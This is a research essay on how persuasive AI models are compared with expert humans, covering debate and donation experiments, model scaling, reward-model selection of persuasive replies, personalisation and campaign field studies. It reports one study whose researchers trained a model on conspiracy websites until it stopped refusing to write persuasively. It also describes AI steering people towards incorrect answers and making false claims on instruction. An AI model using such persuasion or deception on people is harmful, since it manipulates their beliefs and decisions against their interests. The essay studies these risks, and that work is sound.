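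Averages would also hide differences between persuaders if different persuaders succeeded with different listeners. The most obvious possibility is that people are easier to persuade when the persuader resembles them, and campaign researchers have speculated that canvassers do better with voters of their own ethnic group. The evidence doesn't support this well. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* (2024) reports eight experiments that support the claim in its title. Persuaders and listeners might still match in other ways, such as values or style of argument. Testing that would require many conversations between each persuader and each kind of listener, with the same noise and even less data in each comparison.

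## Experiments setting AI against expert persuaders

In 2019, in an early public contest between an AI and an expert persuader, IBM's Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools and Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, argued against. Support for the AI's side fell from 79% of the audience to 62%, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%, according to *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, a forum post by someone who debated competitively for about eight years.

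The scoring probably helped Natarajan, because most of the audience already agreed with the AI, which left it few people to win over and many to lose. The audience also judged, by 58% to 20%, that the AI had given them the more enriching content, so it apparently informed them better than Natarajan did while persuading them less.

General-purpose language models then caught up. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, summarises several comparisons. In 2024 Anthropic found its Claude 3 model roughly as persuasive as human writers, and a 2025 review of seven studies found no significant difference between people and language models. Few of the humans in this early work were experts. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, reported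 a clearer lead for AI over people who could earn money by persuading well.

Belluzzo and colleagues arranged debates between an AI and experienced human opponents, and the result was almost a draw. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of the time, a lead of about 8 Elo points, or less than a twentieth of a rung. With only 100 debates, its true win rate could easily be below 50%. Raters gave the AI higher marks than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same marks for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

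### The AI's lead in 2026

Hackenburg and colleagues used six newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the policy conversations, they instructed every model to persuade mainly by giving information, because earlier research had found this worked best.

The AI's average effect of 13.9 points comes from the first two studies. In an analysis pooling the first three, the AI was 8.2 points ahead of random laypeople, 5.9 ahead of professional canvassers and 4.6 ahead of elite debaters. Its lead over the debaters was 6.0 points in the study where both took part under the same conditions. The size of that lead varies between analyses, but the AI was ahead in all of them.

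Among listeners who began by opposing the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Some of these listeners may have needed to move only a few points to change sides, and a few would have done so without any persuasion. But that was equally true whoever they talked to, so the comparison between AI and humans is fair.

None of the 318 estimates for individual humans in the first two studies exceeded the AI's average. These estimates cover 275 people, 43 of whom were debaters measured both before and after coaching. But each person had so few conversations that an unusually good debater would have been hard to detect.

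The lead didn't depend much on who was listening, since the AI did better in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. The AI still did 6.0 points better when the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions, so its lead didn't depend on humans choosing to argue from facts, where a machine might have a natural advantage.

### Raising money

People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so the researchers also tested whether the AI could persuade them to donate money. They gave listeners a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

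Compared with a control group that had chatted about something else, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave 12.9p more on average.

The difference of 14.7p is fairly precise, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is much less precise, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. If the difference is right, the AI could have been anywhere from a little over twice to about eleven times as effective. The AI's lead has also changed between versions of the paper, and was 10.8p in the version Clark quoted in June.

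It isn't clear how the AI did it. Listeners rated it above the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about. The largest gap, 15.0 points, was in how much it helped them plan when and how to give, although it had been told to provide facts about results. The researchers suspect that people who felt convinced rated every method highly.

Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be poor evidence about ordinary donations. The canvassing firm's figures support his caution. Its donors had given an average of about £36.50, and fundraisers skilled at winning gifts of that size may not be especially good at winning pennies. Still, the experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers.

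### Slowing the AI down

To find out how much the AI's longer and faster messages mattered, the researchers also ran 1,396 conversations with a version that had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

The delay was simple to arrange. Software held back each reply for a random time, with a target of 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models that had instructions to write about 51 words often wrote many more or many fewer. The researchers therefore changed each model's instructions every day, using this formula:

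new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose a quarter of the conversations are finished and the model has averaged 63 words. The new target is (51 − 0.25 × 63) / 0.75, or 47 words. If the model averages 47 words from then on, its final average will be 51.

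The method matches the average length of messages, not the length of each one. It worked reasonably well, as the table shows. The last column compares each persuader with the unrestricted AI in the same study.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 points |
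| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.5 | −4.1 points |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The slowed AI did about as well as the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so either could have been slightly better.

Listeners rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found it 7.5 points more humanlike. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came mainly from delivering more information rather than from charm.

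The researchers restricted message length and speed at the same time, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The AI's whole advantage may have come from writing long messages. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply may also have bored people, or given them time to think of objections. Testing one version of the AI that wrote short messages instantly and another that wrote long ones slowly would have shown which mattered more.

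The debater who wrote the forum post calls the evidence mixed and thinks the answer depends mostly on what counts as a fair comparison. For someone worried about the effects of AI, the relevant comparison is the one that doesn't restrict the AI, since nobody will slow a chatbot down in practice.

The AI in these experiments used about five times as many words per message as the debaters, and its lead disappeared when it could no longer do so. This makes the comparison with chess less straightforward, because an engine's greater speed only helps it choose better moves and doesn't let it make more of them than its opponent.

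### What the number of claims explains

The unrestricted AI made about three times as many checkable claims as the slowed one. The researchers then plotted each group's average effect against its average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, for all 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies. A straight line through the points accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human groups alone (0.89) and among the AI versions alone (0.90).

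Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. They also tested a rival explanation. Schoenegger and colleagues had linked their AI's success partly to emphatic words that convey certainty, but the AI in this study used fewer such words than the humans did, so those words can't explain its lead.

On a logarithmic scale, each doubling in the number of claims adds the same amount to the effect. The slowed and unrestricted versions of the AI give an estimate of that amount:

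1. Going from 12 claims to 37 is a rise of about 3.1 times, or 1.62 doublings.
2. The effect rose by 4.2 points, which is about 2.6 points per doubling.
3. Another 4.2 points would take another rise of 3.1 times, to about 114 claims.

A listener might not have time to read 114 claims. Six messages of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, or 48 per claim. At that rate, 114 claims would take about 5,400 words, or over 22 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The slowed AI used fewer words per claim, about 27 if its conversations also ran to six messages. At that rate, the listener could just about read all 114 claims in 14 minutes, with almost no time left to reply.

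In this format, then, an AI that persuades only by making more claims has room for perhaps one more improvement of the same size. Making more claims than that would require a longer conversation or a more patient listener. The effect might also stop rising well before 114 claims if people start to skim.

These figures assume that the claims themselves cause the effect. If so, the coached debaters should have done about 3.7 points worse than the slowed AI, because they made about 4.5 claims per conversation and it made 12, a difference of 1.4 doublings. But they did just as well. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their comparison, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although this could be due to chance.

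If the coached debaters are the starting point instead, the number of claims doubles about three times, from 4.5 to 37, for a gain of 4.1 points, or only about 1.35 points per doubling. At that rate, another 4 points would take roughly 300 claims, far too many for a 14-minute conversation, however concise the AI.

Accuracy seems to have mattered less than quantity. Counting only accurate claims gave a worse fit (R² = 0.75) than counting all claims. But a chatbot can make many claims and still be mostly accurate. The one in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in an earlier experiment by Hackenburg, and 95.7% of them passed the study's threshold for accuracy.

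### Is there any skill left in a short message?

The tie may mean that the debaters and the AI had both nearly reached the ceiling for messages of that length. The debaters had learned through years of competition and the AI through training on huge amounts of text, yet they finished within two points of each other, as two strong players of a shallow game would. On this view, persuasion is closer to tic-tac-toe than to chess when everyone gets the same number of words, and the AI's win came from using more words.

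But the researchers made the slowed AI by taking models they had told to persuade with information, which works better at length, and telling them to be brief. Nobody had trained these models to write the most persuasive 55 words possible, while the debaters had spent weeks preparing and had learned from earlier attempts under the same restrictions. A tie also doesn't mean that either side was near a ceiling, since two average club players can tie at chess.

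The debaters made fewer claims than the AI, which is some evidence that both were below the ceiling. If more claims help, the debaters must have made up for having fewer in some other way, perhaps by choosing better ones or by answering the listener's objection. A persuader who did that and also made 12 claims, as the AI did, should have beaten both. If more claims don't help, this argument fails, but they also can't explain the AI's advantage.

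Much depends on why a larger number of claims goes with a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons, which have very different consequences for skill:

- Each claim may add a little to the effect. A persuader can then improve only by saying more or by finding stronger claims.
- Listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is good. The content would then matter very little, and the skill would be shallow.
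- More claims may raise the chance of hitting on the one argument that this particular listener finds convincing. A persuader who could tell in advance which argument that was would need only one.

The last of these would leave a lot of room for improvement, because the unrestricted AI would be succeeding by trying many arguments, and a better persuader could pick the right one. The data don't distinguish between the three, but an experiment could, by training a model on short messages and measuring whether it became more persuasive than the debaters. Until someone does that, the tie is good evidence that today's models win by saying more, and only weak evidence about how persuasive a short message could be.

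### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers asked all participants to answer the questions again. In the three policy studies, 2,782 people did so, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. It had kept 14% of its original effect and the humans 5%, but these numbers are too uncertain to show that the AI's persuasion lasts better. If the humans had also kept 14%, their remaining effect would have been about 1 point, well within the range consistent with the data.

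The AI's effect didn't fade faster, though there was some reason to expect it would. Its long, quick messages may have left people little time to think of counterarguments, and earlier psychological research has found that opinions formed with less thought tend to be less stable.

The follow-up also helps address the worry, common to all such experiments, that people tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. People are unlikely to keep doing that for ten months, so at least some of the change was real. The follow-up is weaker evidence about the other 11 points, which may have been real changes that wore off or partly politeness.

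Changes in other beliefs may last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But two months is much shorter than ten, and a mistaken belief about a fact may be easier to change permanently than an opinion about policy.

The effect on donations did not last either. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice, and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. But the charity kept the money from the first round. A persuader who wants a single decision, such as a purchase or a vote, needs the effect to last only until the listener acts.

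### How far the results carry over

Hackenburg and colleagues note that their conclusions are limited because the conversations were in text, between strangers, with paid volunteers and very little at stake. Any of these conditions could have favoured the AI. For example, people who are paid to chat will read a long message that they would delete if it arrived on their phone.

Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is, but telling them its aim may matter more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they learned it was trying to persuade them.

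Replies to the experiments have mostly accepted the results and questioned how much they matter. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. The researchers themselves make a similar point, noting that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than how persuasive it is. A mediocre message with a large audience can therefore easily have more influence than a brilliant one that few people see.

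Linch goes further and puts current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in general. He defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, creating ideologies and capturing attention. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects in the world than to the experiments, which he considers contrived.

That lack of visible effects is only indirect evidence about skill. An AI might have had little influence so far because few people have used it to persuade anyone, or because its makers discourage such use. But the experiments can't show that people elsewhere would listen to the AI, because every participant agreed in advance to listen. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments yet, so the estimate of the AI's lead also depends on one group's work.

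### A prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams using simple automated tools, at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". These results might seem to contradict that prediction.

*AI is not normal technology* (May 2026) says the prediction is already being falsified. It cites, among other evidence, a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. But that study measured only opinions, so it doesn't test the prediction.

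The donation experiment comes closer, since it involved trained fundraisers and real money. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier evaluation, in which an AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because the cost was small and people often donate voluntarily. The bonus in the donation experiment was only £1, so by their standard the result doesn't refute them.

The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues fits the prediction's wording better in one respect. When their AI steered people towards incorrect answers, those people earned less, so it did make them act against their interests, though they didn't know it. This counts if the prediction covers people who are misled about what is good for them, and not only people who knowingly harm themselves. Most fraud misleads its victims in this way, so excluding such cases would make the prediction much less interesting.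 The human persuaders in the experiment had a financial incentive, but the prediction is about trained persuaders.

The prediction is therefore still unresolved, but the AI's lead weakens the reasoning behind it, because it shows that trained humans weren't close to the limit in text conversations about policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that speed is the human limitation that matters most in chess, but is irrelevant in most other areas. The results with the slowed AI suggest that they were wrong about where speed matters, because it also limits humans in persuasion. Humans fell behind because they couldn't write enough in the time available, and kept up when the AI had to write at their pace.

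Simple tools might then close much of the gap, as the prediction allows. The experiments didn't let debaters paste in prepared paragraphs, but a debater who could do so would no longer be limited by typing speed. A fairer test of the prediction than any Hackenburg and colleagues ran would use a team of debaters with a good library of prepared arguments, and listeners with something serious to lose.

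## Experiments on what makes AI models more persuasive

Chess programs generally play better when they have more computing power. If persuasion is similar, AI models should become more persuasive as developers make them larger and train them longer. Developers can also tune a finished model to persuade, tell it which methods to use, or give it information about the listener. Researchers have tested each of these changes, and the results give some idea of how much more persuasive models could become.

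### Larger models writing a single message

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest case, in which the persuader writes one message and the reader can't reply. The study compared 24 language models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The 22 open models, which anyone can download, ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time, which the researchers assumed had 300 billion each.

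Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues. Nearly 26,000 Americans then rated their agreement with one of the policies, most of them after reading a message. Messages from a model of average size shifted readers' agreement by 5.8 points. Doubling the model's size added about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase added about 2.9. The researchers describe these returns as sharply diminishing, because each further gain of 0.9 points requires doubling the model's size again.

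Even this trend probably overstates how much size adds to a competent model's persuasiveness. It implies that a model with 300 billion parameters should be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, but in direct comparisons, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than one of the 7-billion-parameter models.

The researchers also checked whether each message was legible, on topic and on the right side of the issue. When they adjusted for this, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The smallest models apparently did badly because they couldn't reliably write an argument. The leading models already had perfect scores on these checks, so the researchers expected an "imminent ceiling" on the persuasiveness of single messages.

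But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and nobody had trained these models to persuade. Better messages also seem to have been possible. The standard deviation between individual messages was 3.4 points, compared with 1.0 between models after accounting for size. Some of that spread came from small models writing nonsense. But if the standard deviation among good messages was even 2 points, the best of ten would beat the average by about 3 points. A persuader who could recognise the best one in advance would gain as much as from a tenfold increase in model size.

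### Larger models in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The table shows how much each change to the AI increased its persuasive effect.

| Change | Gain in points |
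|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same for leading commercial models, third experiment | 0.8 |
| Further training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (may be chance) |
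| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The first row fits the earlier finding about single messages. The researchers also report these gains as percentages, which implies that GPT-4o's messages moved readers by about 7.2 points and GPT-4.5's by about 6.9. GPT-4.5's messages were no more persuasive even though it took an estimated five times as much computation to train. However, the two models wrote for different experiments, so this is not a direct comparison.

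In conversation, larger models did seem more persuasive. The largest model used about 60,000 times as much computation in training as the smallest. Companies tune their models in different ways after the main training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size, so the researchers tuned a set of open models on the same 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points.

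Among the models that companies had tuned themselves, the estimate was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. That range is compatible with no benefit from size and with the full benefit found in the other group. Comparisons between individual models show why the trend was unclear. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved listeners by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, which had about 12 times GPT-4o's estimated computation.

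### What a straight line can show about a ceiling

The researchers summarise the effect of size with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation)

Here *a* is a constant. The formula itself has no ceiling, because every tenfold increase in computation adds another 1.59 points, but it can't hold forever, since the opinion scale stops at 100. Further gains would become unaffordable long before that, because another 10 points would take about two million times as much computation.

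A straight line over the range tested also doesn't rule out a ceiling just beyond that range. Suppose no persuader could ever move listeners by more than 20 points, and each tenfold increase in computation closed 13% of the remaining gap. Over four such increases, a model that started at 4 points would rise to 6.1, 7.9, 9.5 and 10.8. These figures stay within half a point of a straight line, too close for any experiment on this scale to distinguish reliably. A flexible curve didn't predict the results significantly better than the researchers' straight line, which is evidence against a sudden levelling-off within the range they tested, but not against a ceiling of 20 points.

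The line also describes only the gains from more computation. The two versions of GPT-4o probably took about the same computation to train, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. By the formula, a gain that large would require about 160 times as much computation. So the slow gains from scale don't show that persuasion is close to its ceiling, because developers may have ways to improve a model that take less computation.

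### Choosing the most persuasive reply

OpenAI doesn't publish how it tuned GPT-4o, so the reason for that improvement is unclear. The researchers also tried tuning models specifically for persuasion. Their most successful method used a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts how well a reply will work:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people, with a record of how far each listener had moved.
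2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment.
4. The reward model scored them all, and the listener saw only the one with the highest score.

The method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Leading commercial models showed no detectable gain in the second experiment and gained 0.8 points in the third.

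The researchers suggest that commercial models gained less because their replies are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A simple formula shows how this works. If the quality of the possible replies follows a bell curve, then:

gain = r × s × m

Here, *s* is the spread in quality between replies, and *r* is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true quality. *m* is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average, which is about 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. If we treat the whole conversation as one choice, the results imply that *r* × *s* was about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the commercial ones.

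Either a smaller spread or less accurate scores could explain the drop. The smaller spread seems more likely, at least for GPT-4o, because the reward model was trained on GPT-4o's conversations and should have scored its replies accurately.

Doubling the gain from writing 12 replies would take more than a thousand replies at every turn. But the method can only find replies that the model already tends to write. A chess player who considered 20 very similar moves might pick the best of them and still miss a much better one. The small gain for commercial models could mean that their usual replies are nearly as good as possible, or only that those replies are nearly all the same. The researchers think that choosing between replies written under different instructions would probably have worked better.

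Making more claims probably explains only part of the 2.3-point gain for open models. The reward model's choices added only 1.15 claims per conversation. Elsewhere in the study, each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, so the extra claims should have added only 0.3 or 0.4 points. A claim may be worth more in a conversation with few of them, but each extra claim would have to be worth about 2 points to explain the whole gain. The reward model probably also helped by choosing better replies, as a skilled persuader would.

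### Training on listeners' reactions

A reward model doesn't improve the persuading model itself. AlphaGo Zero's training improved the player, which then produced better games to learn from. The nearest equivalent for persuasion would be reinforcement learning on listeners' reactions, in which a model talks to people and adjusts towards whatever worked, over many rounds.

One obstacle to training more persuasive models is that chance has a large effect on the result of a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained their open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and this had no clear effect. Each conversation's result had noise of about 20 points, so many of those conversations probably looked successful because the listener was easy to persuade. A model trained to copy them would have learned a lot of ordinary persuasion.

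Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a better result from a similar method. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. When it still refused to write more persuasively, they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' ratings more than the other. The 835 American participants read texts written by the model at one of these stages, texts written by GPT-4, or texts on a neutral subject.

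Training on persuasive arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model. The study didn't test the model before the conspiracy training, so part of this gain may be recovery from that training. The last stage, training on paired arguments, added only 0.03 standard deviations, but the study may not have been sensitive enough to detect a useful gain. The texts by GPT-4 did no better than the neutral ones, which is surprising given how persuasive such models have been in other studies.

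One way researchers can get around the shortage of data is to use reactions that people have already left online. Dalmiere and colleagues describe an earlier project that searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author with similar content but very different numbers of likes. It found 1.57 million pairs. A small model trained using these pairs outperformed GPT-4 at making text more persuasive, by that project's measures. But a like shows that someone enjoyed a message, not that it changed their mind, and they may have already agreed with it.

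Simulated listeners would be cheaper still. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and how they depend on one another. Each message from the persuader changes some of those beliefs, and a language model then writes the listener's reply. An AI judge rated how humanlike this listener was at 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary language model playing the listener.

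That is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a persuader this way, but an AI judge may not detect how simulated people differ from real ones. The ordinary language model was too easily persuaded, even by a naive persuader. The ranking of leading AI models as persuaders also depended on the simulated listener.

### Instructions and personal information

Changing a model's instructions takes a few minutes and can increase its persuasiveness as much as a lot of extra training. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions in their 2025 study. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved listeners by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The second-best instructions beat the basic ones by only 1.4 points. Models told to appeal to listeners' moral values, or to draw out listeners' views before arguing, were less persuasive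 than those given no method.

One set of instructions described all the methods and let the model choose among them. A skilled persuader should do at least as well with this choice as when told to rely on facts, since it could still choose to rely on facts. The models did worse with the choice, by about 0.9 points or more. So they chose their strategies poorly, and a persuader that chose well could do somewhat better.

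The best instructions may also depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same fact-based instructions in an experiment on immigration and the minimum wage. They measured the increase in the share of people on the model's side, so their figures aren't comparable with changes on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4, but they cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

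When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Many people expect AI to be most persuasive when it tailors its arguments to the individual. The researchers tried three ways of doing this:

- telling the model what the listener thought at the start and why;
- training the model on conversations that came with personal details, such as the listener's age, education and party;
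- giving the same details to the reward model.

The average gain from giving the model a file on the listener was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1 point. This seems to be evidence against the idea that a persuader who knew someone well could move them much further. But a model without the file could still learn about the listener during the conversation, so the experiment measured only what the file added. The file's details were also fairly general, and knowing that someone is 45 and votes Labour doesn't tell a persuader which argument about rail fares would change their mind.

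### Whether newer models do better

Comparing generations of a company's models shows whether newer models are more persuasive in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of general ability, because the kind of tuning can also differ. Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in August 2025 with nearly 13,000 people. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people in favour by 22.4 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20.9, GPT-4.1 by 19.0 and Grok 4 by 18.8. On the minimum wage, Claude also came first, but GPT-4.1 came last.

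The models differed by at most 3 or 4 points, which is close to the smallest difference the experiment could detect. Their persuasiveness also didn't closely follow their general ability. Grok 4 wasn't unusually persuasive, even though its maker, xAI, reported that it scored 50.7% on a very hard test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier.

In November 2025, a second experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Across the two experiments, the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They note that all four models in the first experiment beat campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study found no difference between Claude 3.5 and such advertisements. This is some evidence of progress,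 but it relies on comparing separate studies.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used a wider range of models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, the most persuasive models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best, and chose it for the donation experiment for that reason. GPT-5.4 ranked below the older Opus 4.1, so newer models aren't always more persuasive.

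The average effect in those experiments was 13.9 points, higher than for any single model in the 2025 study, where GPT-4o led with 11.8. But the comparison favours the newer models, because they always had the fact-based instructions, had longer conversations, and argued for policies that expert debaters had picked as easy to defend.

In the 2025 study, the best combinations of model, instructions, tuning and personal information moved listeners by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. The 15.9-point figure comes from 500 conversations, so it could be off by about 2 points either way. Even so, older models at their best did about as well as newer models do on average, so there is no clear sign of the rapid, steady improvement that chess programs showed. The 2026 experiments ended in May of that year and can't show whether models released since then have done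 better.

### Whether a persuader has to understand the listener

Strong chess players work out what their opponent is likely to do and plan several moves ahead. A persuader who planned this way would find out what a listener knows and wants, predict how each possible message would change their mind, and choose the most effective one. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuaders need to plan like this.

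They designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals, A, B or C. In one version, these are policies on AI that affect its safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and always wants A. The listener knows only five of them and cares about the three outcomes in a particular way. The researchers chose the details so that:

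- with what the listener knows at first, C looks best;
- if the listener learns everything, B looks best;
- if the listener learns two particular facts and nothing else, A looks best.

A persuader that gives as much information as possible will therefore lose. To win, it has to disclose the two useful facts and withhold the rest. In one condition, the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, and in the other it had to ask.

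The first listener was a computer program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. It believed whatever the persuader disclosed and changed its choice only when the new facts made another proposal better by its own values, so charm and emphasis had no effect. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it could see the program's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

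The researchers then replaced the program with people, first playing the same role and then acting on their own views. This time o3 did better than the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the listener's knowledge and values. It succeeded without the planning that the first experiment required. The researchers think that people are open to rhetoric, or more cooperative than the program, and that o3 is good at exploiting this.

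If human listeners respond mainly to fluent argument, planning around their beliefs may add little, and persuasion would be less like chess than it first appears. But o3 may also have won despite being weak at finding out what a listener knew. Human persuaders could find this out and use it, while o3 was better at making the case once it had the information. A persuader that could do both might beat either. Reasoning models have improved a lot since o3 came out in April 2025, so a model may soon be able to do both.

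A better persuader would have the most to gain from listeners who resist today's models. In experiments with GPT-5, Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message and sorted 84 of them into two groups by how their opinions had moved. One group of 44 barely changed their minds. The other 40 moved a long way early on and then drifted part of the way back. The method would have produced two groups even if people differed only by degree, but a large share of listeners clearly barely moved. Some of these people may have had an objection that a better persuader could have discovered and answered, while others might not have moved whatever anyone said.

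## Evidence from campaigns, occupations and reported cases

Listeners in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to stay. Political campaigns have to persuade people who haven't agreed to listen and aren't paid to. In field experiments run during real elections, some campaigns choose at random which voters to contact, so researchers can measure the effect by comparing those voters with the ones the campaign left alone.

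Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments from the United States and found that, on average, campaign contact had no effect on which candidate people chose. They then added nine new experiments with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. These increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

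Some canvassers could be persuasive even if the average effect is zero. If one canvasser in 20 won over ten voters in every hundred, and the rest won over nobody, the average effect would be half a vote per hundred conversations. To detect that reliably from final votes alone, researchers would need more than 150,000 voters in each group. But if one canvasser in five were that good, the average would be two votes per hundred, which 49 experiments would probably have detected. So either strong persuaders are rare among canvassers, or other canvassers put off as many voters as the strong ones win over.

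An effect of zero can also result from an even contest. By the last weeks of an American general election, both sides have been advertising for months and most voters know which party they prefer, so one more conversation may add nothing, however good it is. Kalla and Broockman's exceptions fit this explanation. Persuasion appeared when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and measured the effect immediately, although it then faded. It also appeared when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked unusually hard to find voters who might change their minds.

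In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to learn which groups of voters were responding, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. The gain came from talking to different people, so an average canvasser with a good list could have won more votes than a gifted one with a bad list.

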